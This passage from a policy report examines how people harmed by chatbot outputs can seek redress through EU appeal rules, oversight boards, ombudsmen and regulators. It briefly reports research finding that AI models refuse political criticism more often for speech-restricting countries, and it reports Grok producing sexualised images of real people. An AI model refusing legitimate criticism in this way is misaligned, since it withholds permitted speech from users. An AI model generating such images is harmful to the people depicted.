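To count as a platform, a service must store information that users provide, at their request, and disseminate it to the public. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) apply this test to each part of ChatGPT. They accept that an ordinary answer fails the first half because no user provided it. They argue that a user's prompts pass the first half, since ChatGPT keeps conversations so that the user can return to them, but fail the second half because the public cannot see them. In their view, even a chat that a user shares through a link fails the test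 as long as ChatGPT has no public directory of shared chats.

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT to which a user has added instructions or files. Users can publish them in a catalogue open to others, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this makes that part of ChatGPT an online platform.

| Subject of the complaint | Rights under Articles 20 and 21? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary answer that the model made up | Probably not, because no user provided it |
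| A web page that ChatGPT's search links to | Not through the designation, since search engines are not platforms |
| A prompt or file in a user's private chat | No, because it is not public |
| A public custom GPT | Probably yes |

Suppose a user publishes a custom GPT that recommends local tradesmen, and the file he uploaded to it calls one plumber a fraudster. The plumber could report the GPT to OpenAI, appeal if OpenAI left it up, and then look for an outside body that covers ChatGPT. If standard ChatGPT invented the same accusation, he would probably have none of these rights, although it could harm his business more because more people use the standard version.

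Legislators could make a right to appeal against a chatbot's own answers much more secure by adding it explicitly. One could argue that courts should instead ignore the distinction between search engines and platforms. Lorente and Gardhouse favour defining a search engine by what a service does, since the EU's AI Act calls for a technology-neutral reading, but a flexible definition does not turn a search engine into a platform. Article 20 also lists the decisions that people can appeal, and they all concern information from users.

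The companies also distinguish between parts of their services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude. It describes Claude's safety training as protection for parts of the service outside the DSA.

The designation could still lead to outside reviews indirectly. The DSA lists carrying out the decisions of dispute bodies as one way very large platforms and search engines can reduce risks. OpenAI could therefore offer to submit disputes about false statements to a certified body and present this to the Commission as one of its measures, though the designation does not require it to.

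### What OpenAI reports about notices

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a forum for developers and the video generator Sora 1. It states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 and refers to out-of-court disputes under Article 21. OpenAI therefore accepts that at least some of its decisions fall under these articles. In 2025, OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the DSA to act against illegal content or to hand over information.

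OpenAI publishes the numbers of notices and complaints in separate spreadsheets, and the letter explains how the company counts them. OpenAI sorts notices by the violation the sender alleged, even if it later acted on a different one. If it deletes a piece of content and also closes the user's account, it counts two actions. It records some warnings as suspensions. Adding up the actions would therefore overestimate how many pieces of content OpenAI dealt with.

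The standard categories are also poorly suited to false outputs. A notice about a defamatory custom GPT and one about an answer the model made up could end up in the same row, although only the first concerns something a user published. To show how it treats people like Holmen, OpenAI would have to count notices about the model's own statements separately and publish how many it upheld, what it changed, and how many complainants appealed.

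OpenAI says that a report of illegal content may lead to removal, restriction or other appropriate action. Removal solves the problem for a custom GPT, but removing a chat answer that accuses someone would delete only one copy, and the model could generate the accusation again.

#### A test of the reporting form

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's European form in September 2025. They opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, asked ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and reported each of the 20 most harmful answers separately. The group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records that within two weeks OpenAI had replied to one report, without identifying which one. The reply did not address the harmful answers or explain what the girl could do next.

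The test was small and came from one account, and some of the other reports may have received a reply later. The test also does not prove that OpenAI broke the DSA, since a harmful answer is not necessarily illegal and Article 16 may not cover answers at all. But it shows a practical obstacle to any appeal, because someone who gets no reply has no decision to challenge and doesn't know whether anyone has read her report.

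### What an outside reviewer of outputs would need

On social media, an outside body reviews a company's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Nobody at an AI company decides to publish a particular answer, so an outside body reviewing a model's outputs would have to start from the company's response to a complaint. The complainant could challenge a refusal to correct the output, or a fix that she considers inadequate. If the company misses its deadline to respond, the reviewer should treat that as a refusal, so that the company can't prevent an appeal by not replying.

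The reviewer would also depend more on the company for evidence. The Appeals Centre could decide some YouTube disputes by clicking on a link, but a model's output usually has no public web address. The company should therefore have to supply any record it still has of the output, any filters or instructions it used, and the results of its own tests and log searches. The reviewer should be able to run further tests on the same product. If the company has replaced the model, it should keep the old version available to the reviewer until the dispute ends. An agreement like YouTube's could protect the privacy of the user who asked the question.

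The standard of review matters just as much. A reviewer who could only ask whether OpenAI followed its own policy might have to uphold a refusal, because OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts. The reviewer should instead ask whether any source supports the accusation, as the company's own staff should have done, and whether the model presents that source fairly.

#### Defaults with consequences

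A default decision carries a greater risk with model outputs than with suspended accounts. A platform that wrongly restores an account can suspend it again when the user next breaks a rule, but if a provider wrongly blocks a true report that a politician took bribes, voters may not learn of the bribes before an election. A corrupt politician could file a complaint and hope the provider finds it cheaper not to respond.

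At present a platform can withhold evidence, lose by default, and ignore the decision, so it has little reason to cooperate. If a company defaults in a case about a private person, it should have to block the disputed claim until it supplies the evidence. If the case is about a public figure, the reviewer should first check whether public sources support the claim, which doesn't require the company's help. In both cases the company should pay a higher fee for a default than for a full review.

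The company should also be bound by the result for small and reversible remedies, such as a narrow block or a new search of its logs. But it should be able to insist that a court decide a claim for compensation for a lost job, because the sums can be large and establishing the facts may require witnesses.

#### Complaints from groups

An outside reviewer could help with discrimination if it accepted many related disputes and judged them together. Civil society groups already send the Appeals Centre large sets of cases and use the decisions to document patterns. A disability organisation could similarly submit several hundred pairs of job applications in which a model ranked the disabled candidate lower. The reviewer would also need authority over the employer or the company that built the ranking software, because the model's provider may not control the instructions that caused the difference.

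The passenger with the useless ticket needs a different dispute body because her complaint is against the airline. A reviewer who knows consumer law can decide it by comparing the chatbot's answer with what the airline later refused to pay.

#### Settling early and checking the repair

Many disputes may not need a ruling. Before ruling, User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, though the rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. An AI provider could also correct its decision when an outside body forwards a complaint with a screenshot that the provider's staff had overlooked.

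After a ruling, the reviewer should check for itself whether the company complied rather than rely on the company's report. It can run the company's tests of the repair, and run them again when the company releases a new model. If the false claim still appears, the reviewer should reopen the case on its own initiative and publish the result, naming the company.

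## Independent oversight boards

An oversight board is a standing panel, set up by a company but meant to be independent of it, that reviews a few selected decisions and publishes its reasons. It can also criticise the rules behind those decisions, whereas out-of-court dispute bodies decide thousands of cases a year and mostly take the company's rules as given. The best-known board is Meta's, and several of its members want AI companies to create something similar.

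### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan for Meta's Oversight Board in 2018, when the company, then called Facebook, faced outrage over the misuse of its users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and over its role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board now has 20 members from around the world. Kenji Yoshino, a board member, explains in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino's *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026) that members first ask whether Meta followed its own rules, then whether those rules comply with international human rights law.

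Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, for which it announced $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. According to the board, Meta cannot take this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board's work. The trustees have no role in deciding cases.

Facebook chose the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board, who then worked with the company to select 16 more members (Facebook, *Welcoming the Oversight Board*, 2020). The company cannot remove any of them. Under Facebook's (2019) plan, the board selects later members and the trustees confirm them.

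Users can appeal to the board after Meta has made its final decision on a post, and Meta can refer cases itself. Under the original bylaws, a committee of members serving three-month turns picks the cases. Five members then decide each case. Four of them are chosen at random and the fifth comes from the region concerned, according to Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*. The full board has to approve the decision before publication. The process should take at most 90 days from Meta's final decision, though the board can extend the limit in exceptional circumstances. If Meta refers an urgent case for expedited review, the board must accept it and rule within 30 days, according to Lawfare.

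Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings to remove or restore a particular post unless doing so could break the law. It must respond to the board's other recommendations but may reject them. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta had to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Yoshino recalls fearing that Hun Sen would expel Facebook from the country or shut down the internet. Meta removed the video anyway, but rejected the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

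### Its record and its cost

The board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, as board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. In that figure, a small clarification counts as much as a new policy, and a board that wants its advice accepted may avoid asking for much.

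Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" and says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. One recommendation led Meta to give users more specific notices when it removes content after a government reports it as illegal. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

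Very few people who appeal get a ruling. By the 2022 funding announcement, the board had received more than a million appeals and decided 25 cases. It has since received millions of appeals.

Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported in April 2026 that the board had received more than $280 million from Meta. That is about $1.4 million for each of its 200 decisions. The actual cost per decision is lower, because the money also pays for recommendations and future years, and the trust used some of its funds to set up Appeals Centre Europe. But even a tenth of that amount, $140,000, would be far too much to spend on an ordinary complaint about a chatbot.

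### A fake video of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* describes what happened after the video was posted.

Two people, one of them the councillor, reported the video for bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both appealed to Meta, and again no human looked at it. The other complainant then appealed to the board. When the board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and needed no AI label.

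On September 17, 2026, about ten months after the video appeared, the board ordered Meta to remove it. The majority found that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes, which Meta's rules on hateful conduct forbid. A minority thought the video was about the politician's supposed views and that political speech deserved more protection. The majority would not have removed the video as misinformation, but would have labelled it as high-risk AI content. The board's recommended changes to Meta's policy included giving priority to AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

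The councillor got the video removed, but not on the grounds that it harmed her. The board found no breach of the bullying rules, because they protect public figures less than private people. If the fake had shown her insulting her own voters, Meta might only have had to label it. The video and its album had more than 5,000 views, and people who saw the video will not learn from its removal that she never said the words.

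### The proposal for AI companies

In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos urged the leading AI companies to set up independent bodies that would rule on specific decisions. They want the members to apply standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience, such as human rights law or a charter it has committed to. Human rights law would suit complaints about false statements fairly well, because it protects both reputation and access to information.

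They also set minimum conditions, which Meta's board only partly meets:

| Condition | Meta's board |
|---|---|
| Irrevocable funding | Meta can't take money back, but it can stop adding more |
| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Three-year terms; Meta can't remove members |
| Global representation | Members come from many regions |
| Published, reasoned decisions | Yes |
| A defined remit that can adapt, and a duty to act | Changes to the charter need Meta's consent |
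| Binding rulings distinct from advice, with a public response to both | Yes |

The weaknesses in funding and remit became obvious in 2026. On April 2, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. An AI company could avoid this problem by giving its board an endowment whose returns cover the board's costs. At a 4% return, a board that costs $20 million a year would need $500 million, and few companies would pay that much upfront for a board that criticizes them.

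#### The dispute over Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, which describes the values and judgment it wants the model to have. Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, objects in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the document gives users no rights, appeals or remedies. She wants clear rules, explanations of decisions that materially affect people, and ways to contest harmful outputs, unexplained refusals and patterns of error. She would extend these rights to everyone the model may affect, so they would cover Holmen even if he had never used Claude.

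One defense of Anthropic is that it wrote Claude's constitution mainly to train Claude, and nobody expects a staff handbook to list customers' rights. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, reply that the word "constitution" borrows the authority of public law, although Anthropic remains the "author, interpreter, and arbiter" of the rules. They also cite Anthropic's statement that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

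Whether users have these rights anywhere else matters more than the name. Anthropic's privacy policy promises only reasonable efforts to correct a false statement about someone, and its consumer terms cap what the company will pay. Nossel is therefore right that something is missing, but a separate complaints procedure would address this better than another chapter in a training document.

#### Bodies that AI companies already have

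Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep the company to its mission. It appoints directors to the company's board, and its appointees now hold a majority. It doesn't hear individual complaints, so someone whom Claude falsely accuses of fraud can't ask it for a ruling. Yoshino and Lemos also criticise its secrecy. The agreement that governs it is not public, the trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override them using powers that are poorly understood.

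The trust is stronger than Meta's board in one respect. It can appoint directors who could make Anthropic set up a complaints body and obey it, while Meta's board cannot replace any managers. But formal power can fail in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. In the discussion with Yoshino, the law professor Kate Klonick cites this episode as a reason to doubt whether such structures can be enforced.

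OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the safety of its models. It doesn't rule on complaints about individual answers either.

### The board's own plans for AI

Meta's board would like to do some of this work. In Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, co-chair Paolo Carozza described "really preliminary" conversations with other technology companies. The board began talks with Meta in autumn 2025 about changing the board's legal documents to allow such work. Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) requires the company's consent to any change in the board's charter.

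In March 2026, Turner described the board as "increasingly positioned to serve as an industry-wide resource". By April, Meta had declined to move forward, Engadget reported. Meta competes with the companies the board wants to advise, and has briefed board members on confidential details of its systems.

In May, Meta added 13 million US dollars to the trust that funds its Oversight Board, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money secured the board's operations through 2028. Carozza also wrote that the board would share its lessons with AI developers, but did not mention the board being allowed to rule on their decisions.

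The board can still study other companies' models. In July it published research on 10 models from six providers. The models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect it better, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reported that the board called this "censorship by proxy". The board is also preparing guidance on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, which it describes in *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds* (2026).

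On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. None of this research or advice gives a person harmed by ChatGPT or Claude a right to a ruling.

#### One board or several

Other companies have had little reason to join Meta's board. Yoshino says those he approached turned him down. He suggests that they saw the board as controlled by Meta, worried about confidentiality, and didn't want a competitor to get the credit. He also suggests that they had less reason to join because they could read the published decisions for free. Klonick says several other platforms considered boards of their own but decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one.

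Yoshino concludes that a board founded by one AI company would probably remain that company's board. He would prefer several companies to pay for oversight from the start, and more than one body to provide it. A shared board would also help complainants, because someone falsely accused by three chatbots would not have to argue the same facts three times.

### Objections and replies

Klonick considers the common criticism that the board takes too few cases misguided, since many appeals concern plain errors that Meta is willing to reverse once someone points them out. Yoshino believes that the board's recommendations have had more effect than its rulings because they address the causes of such errors. This is a good defence of the board as a way to improve policy, but it does not help the other 39,999 people who appealed. An AI company would need a separate body, like Appeals Centre Europe,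 for ordinary complaints. That body could refer cases to the company's oversight board when they raise a new question or represent hundreds of similar complaints.

The board also depends on Meta, its founder. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes it as existing "at the whim of its creator" and points out that its rulings technically bind no one. In January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech without consulting the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others then urged the board's members to resign.

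Yoshino replies that Meta has obeyed every ruling on whether a post stays up, including the costly one on Hun Sen. He also asks what the alternative would be, and sees no evidence that the board has delayed regulation such as the DSA. The record shows that a company can keep a voluntary promise for years, but Meta's promise concerned individual posts, which rarely affect its profits. An order to change a model that hundreds of millions of people use could cost far more, so a contract that complainants can enforce in court would be safer than a promise.

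Even a ruling within the board's 90-day limit would come too late for a nurse about to lose her job because of a chatbot's false claim. The expedited procedure is of limited use to her because, under the original bylaws, only Meta could start it. Complainants should also be able to request an urgent ruling, with serious accusations blocked until the board rules.

The board awards no compensation. Nossel acknowledges that it is "not a court or justice system". This matters little to the councillor, who wanted the video removed, but an opinion from the board would not repay the passenger who lost the price of her ticket. A company could agree in advance to pay small sums on the board's order. Larger claims need a court, where the board's findings might serve as evidence.

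The last objection is specific to AI. Meta's board reviews decisions about posts, which stay the same, but a model may accuse someone in one answer and not in the next, so overturning a single answer would achieve nothing. However, the July research shows that a board can assess how often a model behaves a certain way. If the true refusal rates are 34% and 14%, about 70 independent requests of each kind are enough to detect the difference reliably. A board could likewise review how often a model makes a false accusation and the company's refusal to reduce that frequency.

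### What a ruling on a model could order

Suppose a board upheld a complaint from Holmen about the false murder story. It could order four things:

| Order | In Holmen's case | Should it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired output | Stop the model from claiming that he killed his sons, in every product the company controls | Yes |
| A retest | Show how often the claim still appears, now and after each new model | Yes |
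| A published explanation | State what went wrong and which repair the company made | Yes, with private details removed |
| A changed rule | Treat accusations without any source as invented | No, but the company must answer publicly |

The order to repair the output should set a maximum error rate. If the board demanded that the claim never appear again, the company could comply only by blocking Holmen's name, and perhaps not even then. To show that the model gives fewer than one false answer in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without an error, by the rule of three. Testing English and Norwegian separately would take about 6,000. Software can run these tests, and the board could choose some of the prompts itself so that the company can't prepare for all of them.

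For an accusation of murder, the board could set a stricter limit of one in 10,000 and require 30,000 attempts. If a new model fails the retest, the company should block the accusation until the model passes.

If the board publishes its explanation, a model that searches the web may find it and repeat the accusation without mentioning that it was false, a risk that Meta's board rarely faces. The board should leave out the complainant's name unless he wants it included, and state in the first sentence that the claim is untrue. Holmen has already gone public, so he might welcome a ruling that clears his name, but someone falsely accused in an answer that only three people have read probably would not.

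Changes to rules would help the most people, but they carry the greatest risk of error. A rule against repeating accusations without a source could suppress true reports if the company applied it carelessly. The company should be free to reject the board's recommendation to change a rule, provided it publishes its reasons and data on how the existing rule works. If people then won a series of complaints about the same error, the board could cite them when it recommended the change again.

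In the rejected job applicant's case, the board could order the provider to run paired tests and publish the gap between disabled and other candidates. It could not order the employer to reconsider her application unless the employer had also accepted its authority. The company that built the ranking software could make this a condition of sale, so that any employer who buys the software agrees to have a person review any application the board sends back.

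## Ombudsmen and regulators that take individual complaints

A company cannot opt out of an ombudsman or regulator that the law creates, whereas Meta can cut funding for its Oversight Board because the board exists by Meta's choice. An ombudsman exists to settle individual complaints, while a regulator may look into one without giving the complainant a ruling, as under the EU's AI Act. No country appears to have an ombudsman for AI yet, but Britain has had one for banks and insurers for 25 years.

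### The UK Financial Ombudsman Service

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for the damage from a burst pipe. The customer must first complain to the insurer, which has up to eight weeks to answer. If she is unhappy with the answer, she has six months to take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as the service explains in *Make complaint*. She can also go to the service if the insurer doesn't answer in time. She pays nothing and does not need a lawyer.

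At the Financial Ombudsman Service, an investigator studies the evidence from both sides and recommends an outcome, which ends most cases. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman looks at the case afresh and issues a final decision. According to the service's *How we resolve complaints*, the test is what is "fair and reasonable" in all the circumstances. The ombudsman considers the law, regulators' rules, codes of practice and good industry practice, but may reach a different result from a court. This test would help the passenger misled about refunds by the airline's chatbot, because she might not have to prove that the airline was careless.

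The decision binds the insurer only if the customer accepts it by a set date. If she rejects it, the insurer owes her nothing under it, but she may still be able to sue. Neither side can appeal the result. A court can review only whether the decision was lawful, which mostly means rational and reached by a fair process. This makes the ombudsman much stronger than the dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act, whose decisions platforms can ignore. It can order a firm to pay up to £455,000, or up to £205,000 if the events took place before April 2019, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *FCA confirms increase award limits*.

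The figures below come from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026), except the share upheld, which comes from the service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

| April 2025 to March 2026 | |
|---|---|
| New cases | 214,872 |
| Cases resolved | 224,261 |
| Upheld in the customer's favour | 30% |
| Resolved within three months | 46% |
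| Resolved within six months | 77% |
| Cases waiting at the end of the year | 157,990 |
| Cost per resolved case | £1,174 |

The two speed figures leave out complaints about commission on car loans. The service could not move 92,956 of the waiting cases forward, mostly because courts and regulators had not settled how to treat those commissions. An AI ombudsman could face similar delays if thousands of complaints depended on one undecided point of law.

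#### Who pays

Financial firms pay for the Financial Ombudsman Service through a yearly levy and a fee for each case. In 2025/26 the levy raised £72.2 million and the case fees about £138 million. Each firm outside the largest groups got three free cases, and seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fee. The service raised the standard fee from £650 to £680 in April 2026.

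A firm owes the case fee even if it wins, so it saves money by settling a small claim early. Jake Moffatt lost less than £400 on his Air Canada tickets. An airline facing a £680 fee would have spent less by paying him at once than by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The fee also lets people use weak claims to put pressure on firms. Companies that bring claims for customers used to refer cases in bulk, and customers or their representatives withdrew or abandoned 35% of all complaints in 2024/25. In April 2025 the service began charging these companies, but not customers who complain directly, and the share of complaints withdrawn or abandoned fell to 18%.

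#### A narrower test

The British government thinks the Financial Ombudsman Service has too much discretion. In Parallel Parliament's extracts from the House of Lords debate, a minister argues that the service sometimes acts as a "quasi-regulator", because its decisions in effect set minimum standards for firms. Under the Financial Services and Markets Bill, the ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly if it had met its obligations under the rules of the industry's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The Centre for Responsible Credit's *The Financial Services Bill* objects that this leaves customers "a much narrower pathway to redress". The bill finished its Lords committee stage in July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Bill concludes Lords committee stage* (2026).

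The government's approach makes some sense for banks, which have a long rulebook, but it would work badly for chatbots. If no rule limits how often a model invents a criminal record, an ombudsman who could only apply the rules would have to dismiss Holmen's complaint. An AI ombudsman would need the wider test at first, and regulators could later turn its decisions into rules.

### What an AI ombudsman would need

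Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, warns that people who follow bad financial "advice" from an AI platform are unlikely to be able to rely on the financial ombudsman. A customer can presumably complain to the ombudsman about her bank if the bank's own chatbot gives her a wrong answer, but she probably can't complain to it about anyone if the same answer comes from ChatGPT.

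The service works partly because it covers a closed list of firms. A company needs permission to run a bank, so the authorities know whom to charge and whom to order to pay. A legislator could easily list the ten or twenty largest providers of general-purpose models, and perhaps the main sellers of recruitment software, but not every airline, employer and shop that uses a model. Complaints about these businesses would have to go to whichever body already covers their industry, if one exists.

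The people most likely to complain about a bank are its customers, and the bank knows who they are. An AI ombudsman would also have to accept complaints from third parties harmed by what a model says. If it copied the financial rules too closely and required a contract or an account, it would turn away the people with the fewest other options.

The last difference is that a bank keeps statements and letters for years, while OpenAI may erase a deleted chat within 30 days. If an AI company had eight weeks to answer a complaint, as a bank does, a deleted chat could be gone before the complaint reached an ombudsman. The ombudsman would therefore depend on the company having saved the chat when the complaint first arrived.

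Cost is a smaller obstacle. OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests in 2024. If one in ten had gone to an ombudsman, at £1,174 each, the bill would have been about £9 million. Testing a model might make each case more expensive, but a large provider could afford several times that amount. A start-up with 20 employees might not be able to, so it would need some free cases, as small financial firms have.

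The office should expect a lot of AI-written text. In a small sample of cases at the financial ombudsman, up to a third of the replies to investigators' assessments seemed to be largely AI-written. Harris welcomes the clearer replies, which can help people who struggle with writing, but others cite laws or past decisions that don't exist. Some professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, and staff have to check the claims in such submissions.

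#### Proposals so far

Calls for an AI ombudsman go back at least to 2022, when a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, urged regulators to appoint one to investigate complaints and monitor problems with the technology, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022). The Nashua Telegraph's *Artificial intelligence's redress problem* (2023) proposed an independent arbiter that would also keep a public record of AI incidents, so that developers could learn from one another's mistakes.

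The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, recommended in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that the British government explore creating an ombudsman. It argued that existing routes are too expensive and unrealistic for many people, and that an ombudsman would show regulators what harm was occurring. The case for a single place to complain has not weakened since. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators whose work touches on AI and none devoted to it, so a rejected job applicant can't reasonably be expected to know which one to contact.

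The Australian consumer group CHOICE prefers a digital ombudsman for all online harm, including harm from AI. This would avoid arguments over whether AI caused a problem. *Redress and Remedy*, by the digital rights group Masaar, recommends an AI ombudsman service and rights for groups to seek redress together.

The proposal closest to a government came from Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament. In March 2026 he wrote to the digital minister to suggest an AI ombudsman, www1.ru (2026) reported. The ombudsman would take complaints from people and organisations about decisions made with AI, study errors and inaccurate information, and help settle disputes before they reached court. None of these proposals appears to have led to a working office.

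### Data protection authorities

Anyone in the European Union can complain for free to a data protection authority about false information that a company holds or produces about them. The authority can order the company to correct the data, erase it or restrict its use, and can fine the company up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers directly against the maker of a model. Complainants who want compensation have to go to court, because the authority cannot award it.

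The law sets no deadline for a decision. A complainant who hears nothing from the authority for three months can ask a court to make it act, but a letter saying that the case is in progress satisfies the authority's duty to give news. In one lengthy case, the privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority about ChatGPT on August 29, 2023, according to the *OpenAI GDPR Complaint supplement*. CoinGeek's *OpenAI faces probe in Poland over alleged breach of data protection rules* reported that ChatGPT had given false information about the complainant and that his attempts to correct it had failed.

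The authority announced within weeks that it was investigating and would put a number of questions to OpenAI (Reuters' *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*). In May 2025 its president said that a decision would come in the following weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No decision appears to have followed.

Normally the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads the case, which is a common cause of delay. Olejnik's lawyers tried to avoid this by arguing in the *OpenAI GDPR Complaint* that the rule did not apply to OpenAI. They relied on the reasoning that the French authority used when it fined Google in 2019. A local authority is easier to reach but not necessarily faster. Olejnik's case has taken longer than Noyb's two complaints about ChatGPT, which went to Ireland and were also still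 pending at last report.

### Regulators for online harm

Australia, Singapore and India have offices that deal with harmful material online. They act much faster than data protection authorities, but most of their powers concern the online service where someone posts the material.

#### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, takes complaints about online bullying and abuse, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal material such as child abuse. It can order a site to remove material within 24 hours or face penalties, according to Stomp's *New online harms support centre to begin operation in 2026*. Victims of bullying or abuse must complain to the site and wait 48 hours before going to eSafety, but they can report intimate images to eSafety straight away.

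A removal notice goes to the site, the hosting company or the person who posted the material. eSafety also has some power over the makers of models. Digital Policy Alert notes in *eSafety Commissioner initiated investigation into X regarding Grok generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that Australia's Online Safety Act applies to generative AI services as well as social media. Their providers must take steps to prevent certain kinds of material, above all child sexual abuse material. A complaint can prompt eSafety to check those steps, but the complainant cannot require it to do so.

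#### Singapore's Online Safety Commission

Singapore's commission, which is modelled on eSafety, opened on June 29, 2026. Singapore created it partly because a study by the country's media regulator found that platforms had not acted promptly on more than half of users' valid complaints about harmful posts (Reuters, *New Singapore law empowers commission to block harmful online content*, 2025).

The commission began with the five harms the government considers most common and severe: online harassment, stalking, intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harm). Rajah & Tann's *Online Safety Commission begins operations on 29 June 2026* notes that eight more will follow in stages. They include false material and statements that damage a reputation, so someone in Holmen's position may eventually be able to use the commission.

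Singapore's Online Safety Commission can do more than order a takedown. According to Mothership's *New Online Safety Commission* (2025), it can restrict the responsible person's account, let the victim post a reply, and make a platform reveal that person's identity. Newswav's *New Singapore law empowers agency to block harmful online content* adds that it can tell internet providers to block a group page or an entire site. The same law lets victims sue. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Partial commencement of Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026) explains that the law places duties on people who post harmful content, those who run online spaces and those who operate platforms. A provider whose model makes up an accusation in a private chat does not clearly belong to any of these groups, and a right to reply does little for the victim if the only person who read the accusation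 has already closed the chat.

#### India's Grievance Appellate Committees

India's Grievance Appellate Committees hear users' appeals against platforms. A user first complains to the platform's grievance officer. The committees say the user can appeal within 30 days of the officer's answer, or if no answer arrives within 30 days. The procedure is entirely online, and the committees aim to decide within another 30 days. Platforms must comply with the committees' orders.

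Few people used the committees at first. They received 1,065 appeals between March 2023 and June 2024 and dealt with 937 of them, News On AIR's *Govt informs 1065 cases filed, 937 disposed by Grievance Appellate Committees* (2024) reported. Appeals had risen to more than 300 a month by the second year, The Hans India's *Safe internet Govt's GAC resolves 2081 user appeals against social media intermediaries* reported, but that is still very few for a country with hundreds of millions of social media users.

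The committees can act only against an "intermediary", a company that carries or stores other people's content. X is an intermediary when a user posts an image there. OpenAI could argue that it is not one when ChatGPT writes an answer, because the answer is not someone else's content. The European appeal rules probably do not cover such an answer for much the same reason.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

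From late 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and children, to show them in revealing clothing. Grok often posted the result publicly, under the original photograph. xAI makes Grok and has owned X since March 2025, so one company controlled both the model and the site. This made the case unusually easy for regulators. If a user makes such an image with one company's model and posts it on another's site, an order to the site does not affect the model.

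What a victim could ask for in January 2026 depended on where she lived.

| Place | What she could ask for | Could it lead to a change in Grok? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A removal notice from eSafety | Yes, if eSafety also enforced the safety duties |
| European Union | Erasure of the image as unlawful use of her data | Yes, by order of a data protection authority |
| India | Removal by X within 24 hours, then an appeal to a committee | Not through her own appeal |
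| Singapore | A court case against the person responsible, as the commission had not opened | No |
| United States | A report to the police, if the image was explicit enough | No |

#### What regulators did

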